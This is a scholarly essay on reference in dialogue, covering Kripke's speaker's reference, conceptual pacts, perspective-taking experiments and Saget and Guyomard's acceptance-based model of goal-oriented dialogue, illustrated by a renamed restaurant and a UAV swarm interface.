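Kripke (1977), in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, denied that Donnellan had found anything special about descriptions. In his example, two people see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other says he is raking the leaves. They have talked about Smith in some sense, but nobody concludes that "Jones" is sometimes a name for Smith. Kripke therefore separated the *semantic referent*, what the words stand for in the language, from the *speaker's referent*, what the speaker wants to talk about. If a man in the next corner is the only one drinking a martini, the guest's words refer to him, even though the guest is talking about the man with the water.

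Kripke also imagines a community whose language, by stipulation, works exactly as Bertrand Russell thought English did, so that a sentence about "the man drinking a martini" is true only if exactly one man is drinking one. Its speakers would still sometimes mistake water for gin, call the man drinking it "the man drinking a martini," and be understood. So the fact that English speakers do the same can't show that English descriptions have a second meaning.

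That is a strong argument about meaning, but it fits the usurper case poorly. Kripke defines the speaker's referent as the thing the speaker wishes to talk about and *believes* to be what the words stand for. The visitor at court does not believe this of the usurper, so by this definition the visitor's words have no speaker's referent. Kripke sets such cases aside in a footnote, largely to keep the exposition simple, and says that a more refined account could admit them without much changing. That may be true for a theory of meaning, but a theory of the speaker's attitude would change a good deal, because the definition would have to replace the belief that the description fits with something else.

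Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, proposes adding public reference, which is reference to the object that publicly available cues indicate to be the speaker's referent. At court, the throne and the local habit of speech are such cues, and they indicate the usurper whatever anybody privately thinks. Others would rather not add kinds of reference, and Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, questions even Kripke's original distinction between speaker's reference and semantic reference.

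### Labels that partners keep

Philosophers invented all of these cases. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, suggest that ideas about referring changed when researchers moved from armchair reasoning to laboratory and field studies.

In the best-known early experiment, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had eight pairs of people arrange twelve abstract figures made from geometric pieces. One partner, the director, could see the correct order and had to describe each figure so that the matcher could put it in its place. Each pair did this six times with the same figures. Directors needed about 41 words per figure in the first round and about eight in the sixth. One director began by saying that a figure looked like someone skating and describing its arms, and ended by calling it "the ice skater".

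Shorter descriptions alone don't show that the partners have agreed on anything, since a director might just be getting quicker. Brennan and Clark's *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996) looked for evidence of such agreement using pictures of ordinary objects. When a loafer appeared among other shoes, directors had to call it something like "the pennyloafer". Later, the loafer was the only shoe in the set. "The shoe" would then have been shorter and sufficient, but directors often kept saying "pennyloafer", and they were more likely to do so the more often the pair had used the word.

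A theory on which speakers give just the information their hearers need cannot explain this. Habit can, but it does not explain why some directors, whom Brennan and Clark gave a new matcher at this point, were more likely to go back to "shoe". Brennan and Clark concluded that the first pair had made a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement to describe the thing in a particular way, which did not bind anyone else. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) similarly hold that speakers choose their wording based on their common ground with the particular partner.

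If pacts are agreements, breaking one should cause trouble, but only for the people who made it. Metzing and Brennan tested this in *When Conceptual Pacts Are Broken* (2003). A participant and a confederate settled on a name for an object, such as "the shiny cylinder". Later, either the same confederate or a newcomer called it something equally apt, such as "the silver pipe". Participants were slower to find the object when their old partner changed the name, as if they suspected the partner meant something else. They showed no such delay when a newcomer used the new name.

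Other researchers have found the same disruption without an agreement between speaker and listener. In *You Said It Before and You'll Say It Again* (2007), Shintel and Keysar report that listeners expected a speaker to stick to an earlier term even when the speaker did not know that they had heard it. She could not have made a pact with them about the term, so they probably just expected her to be consistent. In *Perspective-Free Pragmatics* (2007), Kronmüller and Barr tracked eye movements and found that a new name for a familiar object at first disrupted listeners' comprehension regardless of who used it. Hearing the name from a new speaker helped only later, and giving listeners a second task interfered with this later stage.

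These results are compatible with Metzing and Brennan's findings but change how to interpret those findings. Listeners seem to start from a general expectation that an object keeps its name, then adjust for who is talking.

### Whose point of view comes first

Speakers may do something similar. Horton and Keysar's *When Do Speakers Take Into Account Common Ground?* (1996) compares two models. In the first, speakers plan their words from the start around the information they share with the listener. In the second, which Horton and Keysar call "monitoring and adjustment", speakers plan from their own point of view and correct the plan if they have time.

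Speakers in the experiment described shapes moving across a screen to a listener with a separate screen. A circle might appear next to a larger circle, which makes "the small circle" a natural description. The listener could see the larger circle in one condition but not in the other, where "small" would give little help. Speakers with enough time used such comparisons more when the listener could see both shapes, but this difference disappeared when they had to begin quickly. Saget and Guyomard take this line of work as evidence that people use several strategies requiring different amounts of effort, and that they attend less to what is shared as time runs short.

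Listeners make comparable mistakes. In Keysar, Lin and Barr's *Limits on Theory of Mind Use in Adults* (2003), each participant hid a roll of tape in a paper bag. A director who did not know what was in the bag then asked the participant to move "the tape", meaning a cassette in plain view. Over four such trials, roughly seven in ten participants tried at least once to move the bag, although they knew the director couldn't have meant the hidden tape.

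Two other studies count against the idea that people begin from their own perspective alone. In *The Effects of Common Ground and Perspective on Domains of Referential Interpretation*, Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) placed two identical shapes in front of a listener, one of them hidden from the speaker. Very early on, listeners looked more at the shape that both people could see, though the hidden one still distracted them. In *The Role of Perspective in Identifying Domains of Reference*, Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008) used two pairs of objects, such as a big and a small duck and a big and a small box, with the small box hidden from the speaker. When listeners heard "the big", they looked towards the big duck before the noun came. They had apparently taken into account that a speaker who saw only one box would have no reason to call it big.

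The two sets of results differ less than the researchers' models do. In all these experiments people use what they know about their partner, and in most their own knowledge also interferes. The researchers disagree about how early the partner's view has an effect, which seems to vary with time pressure and how strongly the other object competes.

These experiments suggest what using a description one believes false would involve, though none of them included such descriptions. A guest who can see that the glass contains water will tend to think first of "the man with the water". To say "the man with the martini" because the listener thinks the glass holds one, the guest would have to hold back their own description, which is close to what Soter calls gating. Hurried speakers would probably do this less often.

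Keysar's *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997) points out that, to show that common ground affects speech, an experimenter has to keep the information the same and vary only whether the two people share it. Otherwise a simpler theory, that people use whatever information they have, will explain the results just as well. Horton and Keysar's experiment meets this standard, because the speaker sees the larger circle in both conditions. Brennan and Clark's change of matcher comes close, since the director remembers "pennyloafer" either way, but seeing a different face may also affect what comes to the director's mind.

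### How many levels a dialogue system needs

Designers of dialogue systems had to decide how much of Ann's endless list to build in. Taylor, Carletta and Mellish examined existing systems in *Requirements for Belief Models in Cooperative Dialogue* (1996). They found that few systems supported deeply nested beliefs, and that those that did had no need for them except in some situations involving deception. According to Saget and Guyomard's account of this result, cooperative systems mostly don't need more than the second level of nesting, which is what one agent thinks another thinks a third thinks. The third agent may be the first one again.

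In Ann's case, the second level is the third condition on her list, what she thinks Bob thinks she thinks. Taylor and colleagues argue that when people cooperate, reasoning at deeper levels only repeats what the shallower levels have already settled. Because agents do sometimes need to reason about what is mutually believed, Taylor and colleagues propose merging the second level and all deeper levels into one category. Clark and Marshall similarly suggested that Ann stores "Bob and I mutually know this" as a single item.

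The exception is an agent who can observe a deeper level directly, as Ann does when she secretly watches Bob find her pencil mark. A system with merged levels could not represent her position exactly. Taylor and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an agent that could represent it might say something no human listener would follow.

Two levels of nesting are enough for descriptions that both parties openly reject. The visitor knows that the courtiers don't think the man is king, and knows that they know the visitor doesn't either. A description that only the speaker rejects is harder to handle. Saget and Guyomard point out that when a speaker knowingly uses a partner's outdated name for a restaurant, a model built only from beliefs has to treat this as deception. Deception is the one case where Taylor and colleagues allowed that deeper nesting might matter.

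### An attitude, or memory and habit

Saget and Guyomard argue that a pact cannot be a shared belief because a pact is flexible, lasts only as long as the dialogue, and holds with one partner, whereas beliefs persist, do not depend on context, and should combine with one another. The experiments give good evidence that pacts are tied to a partner, and some evidence that they are temporary, since directors drop them when the partner changes.

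There is much less evidence that pacts tolerate falsehood. The shoe that speakers call "the pennyloafer" is a pennyloafer. No one believes that a few geometric pieces are an ice skater, but partners who call them "the ice skater" are describing a likeness they can both see, which is closer to metaphor than to error. In Saget and Guyomard's own example, Tom suggests to Laura that they meet in front of their old school's basketball court, when both know that the court is gone. The exchange is natural, but we can also naturally take Tom to mean the place where the court used to be, and both of them believe that place exists.

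Memory could explain the tie to a partner without any agreement. In *The Influence of Partner-Specific Memory Associations on Language Production* (2007), Horton had participants practise different words with two different people. They later named pictures faster when the person they had practised the word with was there, although that person's presence was irrelevant to the task. A partner's presence can evidently bring a word to mind, which would make "pennyloafer" come more easily with the old matcher than with the new one.

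Patients with amnesia provide further evidence. In *Development of Shared Information in Communication Despite Hippocampal Amnesia* (2006), Duff and colleagues gave such patients a version of the figure-matching task with a partner they knew well. The patients came to use short, stable labels even though their memory for events was severely impaired. People can therefore behave as though they had made an agreement without being able to recall making one. But a later study by the same group, *The Use of Definite References Signals Declarative Memory* (2011), found that the patients were less consistent than healthy speakers in using "the" instead of "a" to mark a label as already shared. People can apparently reuse a label out of habit, but treating it as shared draws on memory of the conversation.

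Beliefs can explain most of what remains. Saget and Guyomard say that a speaker who refers to a thing by a description need not believe the description, but does believe it will let the hearer pick out the right thing. That is an ordinary belief about a means to an end. This belief and a habit of using the word are enough to explain the cases of Tom's basketball court, the guest who knowingly says "martini", and the visitor who asks about the king.

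Acceptance would add something only if people also reasoned from the description. Suppose two guests know that the man is drinking water but have called him "the martini man" all evening. When his glass is empty, one of them offers to get him another drink and comes back with water. The guests used the label to identify him but not to decide what to pour, so they have not taken it as a premise that he drinks martinis. The visitor to the court, however, would be using "he is the king" as a premise while believing it false if the visitor stood when the usurper entered, asked him for a royal pardon, and worked out from the length of a king's audiences when to come back for an answer.

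## Separating the aim of a dialogue from the strategy used to reach it

Two guests who call a man "the martini man" want to identify him to each other, and a false label can do that as well as a true one. Saget and Guyomard first presented a theory of dialogue based on this idea in 2006. It concerns *goal-oriented dialogue*, which is conversation that serves another task, such as arranging to meet. They hold that the aim of such dialogue is to be understood well enough for the task, and that an utterance is a tool for that aim, so its truth matters only if the task requires it.

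They oppose what they call the *sincerity hypothesis*, which they find in Grice, Stalnaker and Clark. On this hypothesis, a speaker L who refers to an object o with a description must meet this condition, where A is the addressee:

MB_{L,A}(descr(o))

Here descr(o) means that the description fits o, and MB_{L,A} means that, from L's point of view, L and A mutually believe it. In *Collaborative model of interaction and Unmanned Vehicle Systems' interface*, Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008) agree that people can make themselves understood by saying true things, but they object that the hypothesis confuses the aim of an interaction with one strategy for achieving it.

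### Talk in the service of something else

Saget and Guyomard take the idea that dialogue has two planes from the psychologist Herbert Clark. Bangerter and Clark (2003), in *Navigating joint projects with dialogue*, illustrate it with Anna and Benoit, who are making dinner. On one plane, they talk to settle what to eat and who will prepare the potatoes. On the other, they manage the talk itself. If Anna asks where the skillet is and Benoit replies "Where's the what?", he is dealing with the conversation before he deals with the dinner.

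People's choice of small words in conversation closely follows the task they are doing. Bangerter and Clark drew on eight collections of conversations, about 3.5 million words in all, and analysed four in detail, including one in which students directed partners who were building Lego models. People used "uh-huh", "m-hm" and "yeah" to continue with a step, and "okay" and "all right" to begin or finish one. For example, two men moving benches might start with "Okay, let's move this bench first", but they would not use "uh-huh" to start.

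Saget and Guyomard also distinguish being part of an activity from serving it. When two men move a bench, lifting it is part of the move, while agreeing who takes which end only serves the move. Saget and Guyomard conclude that rational agents need not always act in line with their beliefs when an activity only serves another. One of the men could say "Put it by the piano" when both know the instrument is an electric organ, and the bench would still end up in the right place.

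However, they also count planning and problem-solving as serving activities, and false premises often do damage there. If the men plan their route on the premise that a doorway is a metre wide, but it is narrower than the bench, they will get stuck. So a false premise is not harmless just because the activity serves another one; the task must also be able to tolerate that kind of falsehood.

### Understanding well enough

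According to Clark's criterion, the partners should come to mutually believe that the addressee has understood the speaker well enough for current purposes. Saget and Guyomard admit that this standard is hard to specify because it varies with the people, the task and even the moment in the conversation.

We can make this more exact by comparing the harm a mistake would do with the time another question would take. Suppose Anna is 90 per cent sure which pan Benoit wants. Asking again takes five seconds, and fetching the wrong pan wastes twenty. If she doesn't ask, she loses two seconds on average, so she should just fetch the pan. But if Benoit wants the sauce without nuts, for a guest with an allergy, being 90 per cent sure is not nearly enough.

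People also need to know what kind of understanding a task requires. In *Goals of Referring Acts*, Kronfeld (1986) distinguishes two goals a speaker has when referring to something. The *literal goal* is for the hearer to recognise that the speaker means a particular thing and to understand what sort of identification the speaker wants. The *identification goal* is for the hearer to then identify the thing in that way.

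The requirements, which Kronfeld calls *identification constraints*, differ greatly. "Take this chair to my office" requires the hearer to find the chair by sight, while "Do you remember the brown desk I used to have in my office?" requires the hearer to remember the desk. A detective who finds fingerprints on a murder weapon may remark that the man who left them must be insane. To understand the remark, the hearer only has to connect that man with the murderer, though neither the detective nor the hearer knows who he is. *A Computational Model Of Referring* (Appelt and Kronfeld, 1987) puts the literal goal and the identification constraints into Cohen and Levesque's general theory of rational action.

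Saget and Guyomard pair the literal goal with a task goal, which they call the *discourse purpose*, a term also used in the title of Kronfeld (1988), *The Literal Goal and Discourse Purpose Of Referring*. To meet the task goal, the hearer must know the properties of the referent that the task depends on, so truth can become a requirement again. When Tom asks Laura about posting her letter to 16 Collingham Road, he meets the literal goal if she knows which home he means, but the task goal also requires the correct address.

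A description can also matter for what the speaker wants to convey. In a later paper, Kronfeld gives the example of a statement that the city with the world's largest Jewish community welcomes Israel's Prime Minister. The description helps to explain the welcome. The city's name would identify the city just as well but would lose that explanation. If the description were false, readers might still work out which city it was, and no practical task would fail, but the statement would mislead them. A theory of goal-oriented dialogue therefore has to include what speakers want to suggest among their purposes, along with the practical task.

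### A restaurant that changed its name

Saget and Guyomard's main example is about Tom and Laura, who live in Berlin and once had lunch at a restaurant called Chez Dominique. While Laura is away for two years, the restaurant changes its name to Restaurant la Petite Maison. Tom knows this, but Laura doesn't. On the day she returns, she phones him and suggests lunch at the restaurant where they have been before. He asks which one, she says "Chez Dominique", and he says "Ok".

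Let N be the proposition that the restaurant's name is Chez Dominique. The first model tries to explain the conversation by common belief. Saget and Guyomard define common belief from one person's point of view:

MB_{i,j}(p) if and only if B_i(p ∧ MB_{j,i}(p))

The levels are the same as in common belief, but they are all i's own beliefs. Laura can be in this state about N even though she is wrong about what Tom believes. Tom can't be, because it requires believing N and he knows that the restaurant has a new name. So the model cannot explain why he goes along with the old name.

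The second model uses a nested belief:

B_Tom(MB_{Laura,Tom}(N))

Tom believes that Laura takes N to be common belief between them. This belief is consistent with his knowing the new name and explains why he says "Ok". Saget and Guyomard object that this explanation makes him a deceiver, and that models of deception may need deeply nested beliefs, which take a lot of computation.

The second objection is weak in this case. Tom disagrees with Laura only about the name. At every deeper level, he attributes to her the picture she has. A system like the one Taylor and colleagues proposed, which merges the deeper levels of belief into one, could store his state as a single item. As for deception, Tom does leave Laura with false beliefs about the name and about what he believes, but she will have them whatever a theorist calls his attitude. If he is deceiving her, calling his attitude acceptance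 does not make him honest, and if the omission is harmless, a belief model can represent it as harmless too.

The third model is Saget and Guyomard's own. Tom and Laura collectively accept that a certain description refers to a certain restaurant, o:

CollAcc_{Tom,Laura}(referBy("the place called Chez Dominique", o))

Neither of them has to believe N for this to hold. The agreement is a conceptual pact, and it only has to last until they meet.

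If Tom were the one suggesting the restaurant, he could describe it in several ways. Saget and Guyomard list such strategies in general terms, and the table applies them to his case.

| Strategy | What Tom might say | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use his own beliefs | "La Petite Maison" | Laura has never heard the name |
| Use Laura's beliefs | "Chez Dominique" | He has to remember what she missed |
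| Use beliefs they share | "The place where we had lunch before you left" | It may fit several restaurants |
| Reuse earlier words | Whatever they called it last time | It may no longer work |

Under the sincerity hypothesis, he could choose only the third. That is often a good choice, but in the example Laura first tries something like it, and Tom has to ask which restaurant she means. Hearers have choices too, since they can work through the whole sentence or listen for a key word such as "Dominique" and guess the rest.

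### From an intention to an agreed description

To put this into a formal model, Saget and Guyomard extend the work of the computer scientist David Sadek, who treated a dialogue system as a rational agent with beliefs and intentions. Each act of communication in Sadek's logic has preconditions and an effect for which an agent would choose it. The main rule turns an intention to achieve something into an intention to act:

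I_i p → I_i Done(a_1 | … | a_n)

If agent i intends to bring about p, then i intends that one of the acts a_1 to a_n be done. Agent i must know each of these acts and have no objection to performing it, and the act's intended effect must be p. FIPA, whose standard draws on Sadek's logic, gives the example of Harry, who wants a barbecue and so intends to find out whether it is raining. He could find out by asking Sally about the rain, but not by asking her whether she has bought a certain stock.

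Informing works much as it does in FIPA's standard. In Saget and Guyomard's French paper, its precondition is B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i B_j φ. So if Tom informed Laura that the restaurant's name was Chez Dominique, she could conclude that he believed it. (Their earlier paper misprints the precondition as B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i B_i φ, which cannot be satisfied under axiom 4.)

Saget and Guyomard treat referring as a separate act with different preconditions. The speaker must intend to refer to o and know which thing o is, but need not believe that the description fits. After the act, the hearer believes that the speaker means some particular thing and intends to work out which. The speaker has also *proposed* the description as a way of referring to o, and the hearer knows this.

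When one agent proposes something and the other later accepts it, the result is a collective acceptance:

Done(Prop_{ij}(ψ); a; Accept_{ji}(ψ)) → CollAcc_{ij}(ψ)

The semicolons mean "followed by", and *a* is whatever happens in between, such as a question and an answer. This version slightly improves on the earlier one, which required both acts to have just taken place but did not specify their order.

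A proposal also creates a duty to react. In the earlier paper, the hearer must accept the description, suggest a different one or ask the speaker for another. The French paper also lets the hearer postpone the reaction or leave the negotiation. Agents in Sadek's model act only on intentions that come from other intentions. Saget and Guyomard add *reactions*, in which noticing an event directly produces an intention to respond. They think people learn this habit through repeated social contact, so the agent does not need a separate attitude of obligation.

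Others explain the same behaviour differently. Traum's *A Reactive-Deliberative Model of Dialogue Agency* describes a dialogue agent whose attitudes include obligations and mutual beliefs. Levesque's *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity* derives confirmations and requests for clarification from the partners' joint intention to complete their task. This would explain Tom's "Which one?" very well, since he and Laura both want to have lunch. It is less helpful when a stranger asks the way to the station. Most people feel they should answer, even if only to say that they don't know, although they shared no task with the stranger beforehand. A learned habit or an obligation fits that case better.

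In the restaurant conversation, Laura's first description is a proposal. Tom can't accept it until he has identified the restaurant, so he asks for another description. She proposes "Chez Dominique", and he recognises the place and accepts. In their formal analysis, Saget and Guyomard swap the speakers' lines. This makes the case more striking, because Tom then chooses a name he knows is out of date instead of merely accepting it.

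His "Ok" also does two things at once, accepting the description and agreeing to the lunch. If he said "I know the one, but it's too expensive", he would accept her description but turn down her plan. The model can represent this because it treats the dialogue and the task separately.

Saget and Guyomard derive from the collective acceptance a mutual belief that Laura meant to refer to o. They also conclude that the two partners now mutually believe they will meet at o. Success in the conversation therefore still depends on what the partners believe about each other. The model drops only the requirement that they believe the description.

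The French paper also brings back a kind of sincerity, since it requires people to individually accept any description they propose or accept in the dialogue. But Tom might be too embarrassed to ask a second time, and say "Ok" with no idea which restaurant Laura means. Saget's *Preliminaries to Acceptance-based Pragmatics* distinguishes acceptance, a mental attitude, from *assent*, the speech act of agreeing, which may or may not match the speaker's attitudes. Tom has assented without accepting, but Laura can't tell because she hears only the "Ok".

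### Two changes at once

Saget and Guyomard's comparison of the three models is flawed because the first and third differ in both attitude and proposition, so the improvement could be due to either. The first model uses common belief in N, the proposition that the restaurant's name is Chez Dominique. The third uses collective acceptance of R, the proposition that the description refers to the right restaurant between these two people.

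| Attitude | N: the restaurant's name is Chez Dominique | R: between Tom and Laura, "Chez Dominique" refers to the right restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Common belief | Impossible, because Tom knows better | Possible |
| Collective acceptance | Possible, if Tom goes along with N as Bob went along with "he" | Saget and Guyomard's model |

Changing the proposition from N to R is enough. Tom believes R because he knows which restaurant Laura has in mind. Laura believes R too, and after Tom's "Ok" each can see that the other believes it. R can therefore be common belief between them, even though N cannot. As with the basketball court, Tom chooses his words because he believes they will work and intends to get Laura to the right place.

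This also makes it hard to say what accepting R would add to believing it. They hold that a belief is correct if it is true, and an acceptance if the choices based on it succeed. But R is the claim that a certain tool works, so it is true exactly when the tool works. The two tests of correctness therefore give the same result for R, though they usually give different results, as they do for the lawyer's premise.

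A defender could reply that R is true *because* Tom and Laura have agreed on the description. This is clearest when people invent a label, such as "the ice skater" for a few geometric pieces. Before the partners settle on the label, neither has much reason to believe that it will work, so something other than belief must lead them to start using it. Belief does come second in such cases, but what comes first could be an intention to use the label.

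Other theories of dialogue already have the necessary parts. To explain how people clarify a description, Heeman and Hirst (1995), in *Collaborating on Referring Expressions*, attribute to them an intention to refer and a plan they are currently considering. On the common view outlined in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue*, the hearer's acceptance turns an assertion into a mutual belief and a proposed action into a mutual intention. If Laura's "Chez Dominique" counts as an assertion about the name, this view wrongly implies that Tom believes that N. If it counts as a proposal to use the name for their restaurant, the view correctly implies a mutual intention to do so.

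Saget and Guyomard want to go beyond Stalnaker's notion of acceptance because they think it leaves speakers pretending to be sincere. Stalnaker's account would have Tom treat N as true during the phone call, whereas theirs has him treat the words as useful, which describes him better. He doesn't need to reason from N, and he would stop going along with it if Laura asked him to look up the restaurant's number under C. But because N plays so small a role in their account, an ordinary belief about the words can explain the same behavior.

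### Accepting something for a goal

The logic does not separate acceptance from belief either, because both have the KD45 axioms, which allow an agent to believe or accept something false. Saget and Guyomard allow this for belief because beliefs can be mistaken, and for acceptance because it has nothing to do with how things objectively are. The axioms do not express these reasons, so the difference has to come from Saget and Guyomard's definition of accepting ψ with a view to achieving φ, which is the conditional "if i accepts ψ, then i believes that φ is achievable".

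The conditional causes a problem because, in classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Tom has never considered whether the restaurant closes on Mondays and does not accept that it does, so the "if" part is false and the conditional is true for any φ. He therefore counts as accepting that the restaurant closes on Mondays with a view to having lunch with Laura, and with a view to any other goal.

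Replacing "if … then" with "and" would remove these cases, but the belief would still have nothing to do with ψ. A better definition would combine three conditions:

Acc_i(ψ) ∧ I_i φ ∧ B_i(relying on ψ will help to bring about φ)

These three conditions still aren't quite enough. Tom may want lunch and know that the old name will help him get it, yet rely on the name entirely from habit. He would then meet all three conditions without relying on the name *for the sake of* lunch. The difference depends on whether he would stop if he no longer thought it helped, and a formula about his attitudes at a single moment cannot express that. In their work on unmanned vehicles, Saget and colleagues read the two-place formula as "accepts in order to bring about" without defining it. This avoids the trivial cases but leaves open what follows from the formula.

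The missing context causes the same trouble for Tom as for the host who is also a juror. Suppose Tom really takes N as a premise when he talks to Laura. He then phones the restaurant to book a table and takes as a premise N′, that its name is La Petite Maison. He also accepts that the restaurant has only one name.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acc(N) | His conversation with Laura |
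| 2 | Acc(N′) | His call to the restaurant |
| 3 | Acc(N′ → ¬N) | The restaurant has only one name |
| 4 | Acc(¬N) | Lines 2 and 3, by axiom K |
| 5 | ¬Acc(¬N) | Line 1, by axiom D |

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. Two names can refer to the same restaurant, but one description can also refer to two things. With Laura, "the usual place" may be the restaurant, while with Tom's colleagues it is a bar. Propositions like R therefore don't avoid the contradiction if "the usual place" can refer to only one thing.

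The context index in Acceptance Logic removes the contradiction, because Tom and Laura can accept one referent for "the usual place" at lunch while Tom and his colleagues accept another at work. But the index only labels the context of each acceptance and does not explain why acceptances need to be tied to the right context.

A further rule could supply this. For each context, a designer could list the propositions that the task needs to be true, using something like Kronfeld's identification constraints. For every p on the list for x, and every member i of I, the rule would be:

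(¬A_{I:x}⊥ ∧ A_{I:x}p) → B_i p

If the group is functioning in that context and accepts p, each member must believe p. Without the first condition, members of a group that is not functioning would have to believe everything.

Suppose Laura asks Tom, in a single phone call, to meet her at Chez Dominique and to have a parcel delivered there. The name would be on the list for the parcel but not for the lunch. Tom could accept N for the lunch but not for the parcel, so he would have to tell Laura the new name. The rule would not guarantee that the parcel arrived, because Tom might also have missed the change of name. They would then both believe N and send the parcel to a restaurant that now has a different name.

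### Facts and tools

Saget later proposed a different way to distinguish acceptance from belief. The earlier papers described acceptance as voluntary, all or nothing, dependent on context and directed at a goal. Her *Preliminaries* instead contrasts a *fact* with a *tool*. She links facts to declarative knowledge (knowing that something is so) and tools to procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). She argues that using a single property lets the theory go beyond the contrast between voluntary and involuntary reasoning. In her talk *BAcc*, Saget (2022) describes a framework for conversational agents that uses the new distinction.

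The change solves a problem with *priming*, one of the strategies on the earlier lists, in which people automatically reuse words or constructions they have just heard or used. Someone who hears "Is there a vehicle near the hospital?" may answer "Yes, there are three vehicles near the hospital" without deciding to repeat any of it. If acceptance has to be voluntary, this repetition isn't acceptance, but a phrase can be a useful tool whether or not anyone chose it.

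It also gives Saget her best reply to the objection that belief and intention are enough. Tom may say "Chez Dominique" to Laura as readily as he changes gear, without any view on whether the words will work. Knowing how to get her to the restaurant would then be different from believing R. The amnesic patients who reused short labels seem to have had something like this skill, though their trouble marking labels as shared suggests that treating a label as shared also requires knowing some facts.

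The new distinction fits the lawyer example badly. The lawyer's premise that the client is innocent is a claim about what happened, not a skill. If Saget replied that the premise is also a tool, because the lawyer uses it to build a defence, "tool" would mean anything that serves a purpose, and the link with procedural knowledge would be lost. The premise also conflicts with what the lawyer believes, which was the reason for introducing acceptance. A skill can't conflict with Tom's belief about the restaurant's name, because a skill is neither true nor false.

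Saget also wants the theory to cover cases where people mix strategies, for example by starting from a phrase they have used before and adapting it to what the listener knows. People probably do this, but explaining it may require two notions, one for phrases people know how to use and one for premises they reason from.

### An interface that chooses its strategy

Separating aim from strategy can be useful without a theory of acceptance. *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) applies the separation to a prototype in which one person supervises about a dozen small unmanned helicopters guarding a simulated airbase. The operator must both control the mission and communicate with the interface, so effort spent on one is not available for the other.

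Saget and colleagues propose an *interaction manager*, a component that decides how to phrase messages to the operator and how to interpret the operator's commands. It would choose its strategies according to the mission's workload, which it would estimate from recent events.

| State of the mission | How the system would recognise it |
|---|---|
| Routine patrol | The operator has sent no commands to the aircraft |
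| Patrol with an anomaly | The operator has sent at least one command in the last few minutes |
| Possible threat | There has been one alarm in the last few minutes |
| Intrusion | There have been several alarms in the last few minutes |

In quiet periods, the interface would leave the operator to do more of the clarifying. This keeps the operator alert and builds up shared ways of referring to things. In an emergency, the interface would do more of the clarifying itself, relying on what they had already established. If the operator then said "the zone near the hospital", the system could use the meaning they had worked out an hour earlier instead of asking which zone.

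The design has several strategies and a rule for choosing between them, but it neither contains nor needs an acceptance operator. The paper reports no trial with human operators, so we don't know whether the design would help them. Workload also seems too simple a basis for choosing a strategy. During an intrusion, the operator has less time for questions, but sending aircraft to the wrong zone also does more harm. As with Anna and the sauce, the choice should take into account the harm a mistake would do as well as the burden of asking. This criticism of the rule is easier to make once the aim and the strategies are separate.

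Acceptance is useful when the two parties have to reason from something they don't believe. Suppose the operator runs a drill in which an intruder has entered by the north gate and three of the twelve aircraft are chasing the intruder, though in reality all twelve are on patrol. The operator asks how many are left to guard the rest of the base. To answer nine, the interface has to take the drill's scenario as a premise, work out what follows from it, and keep the result out of its instructions to the real aircraft. If it answered from its beliefs about the real airbase, it would say twelve, which is true but doesn't help the operator with the drill.
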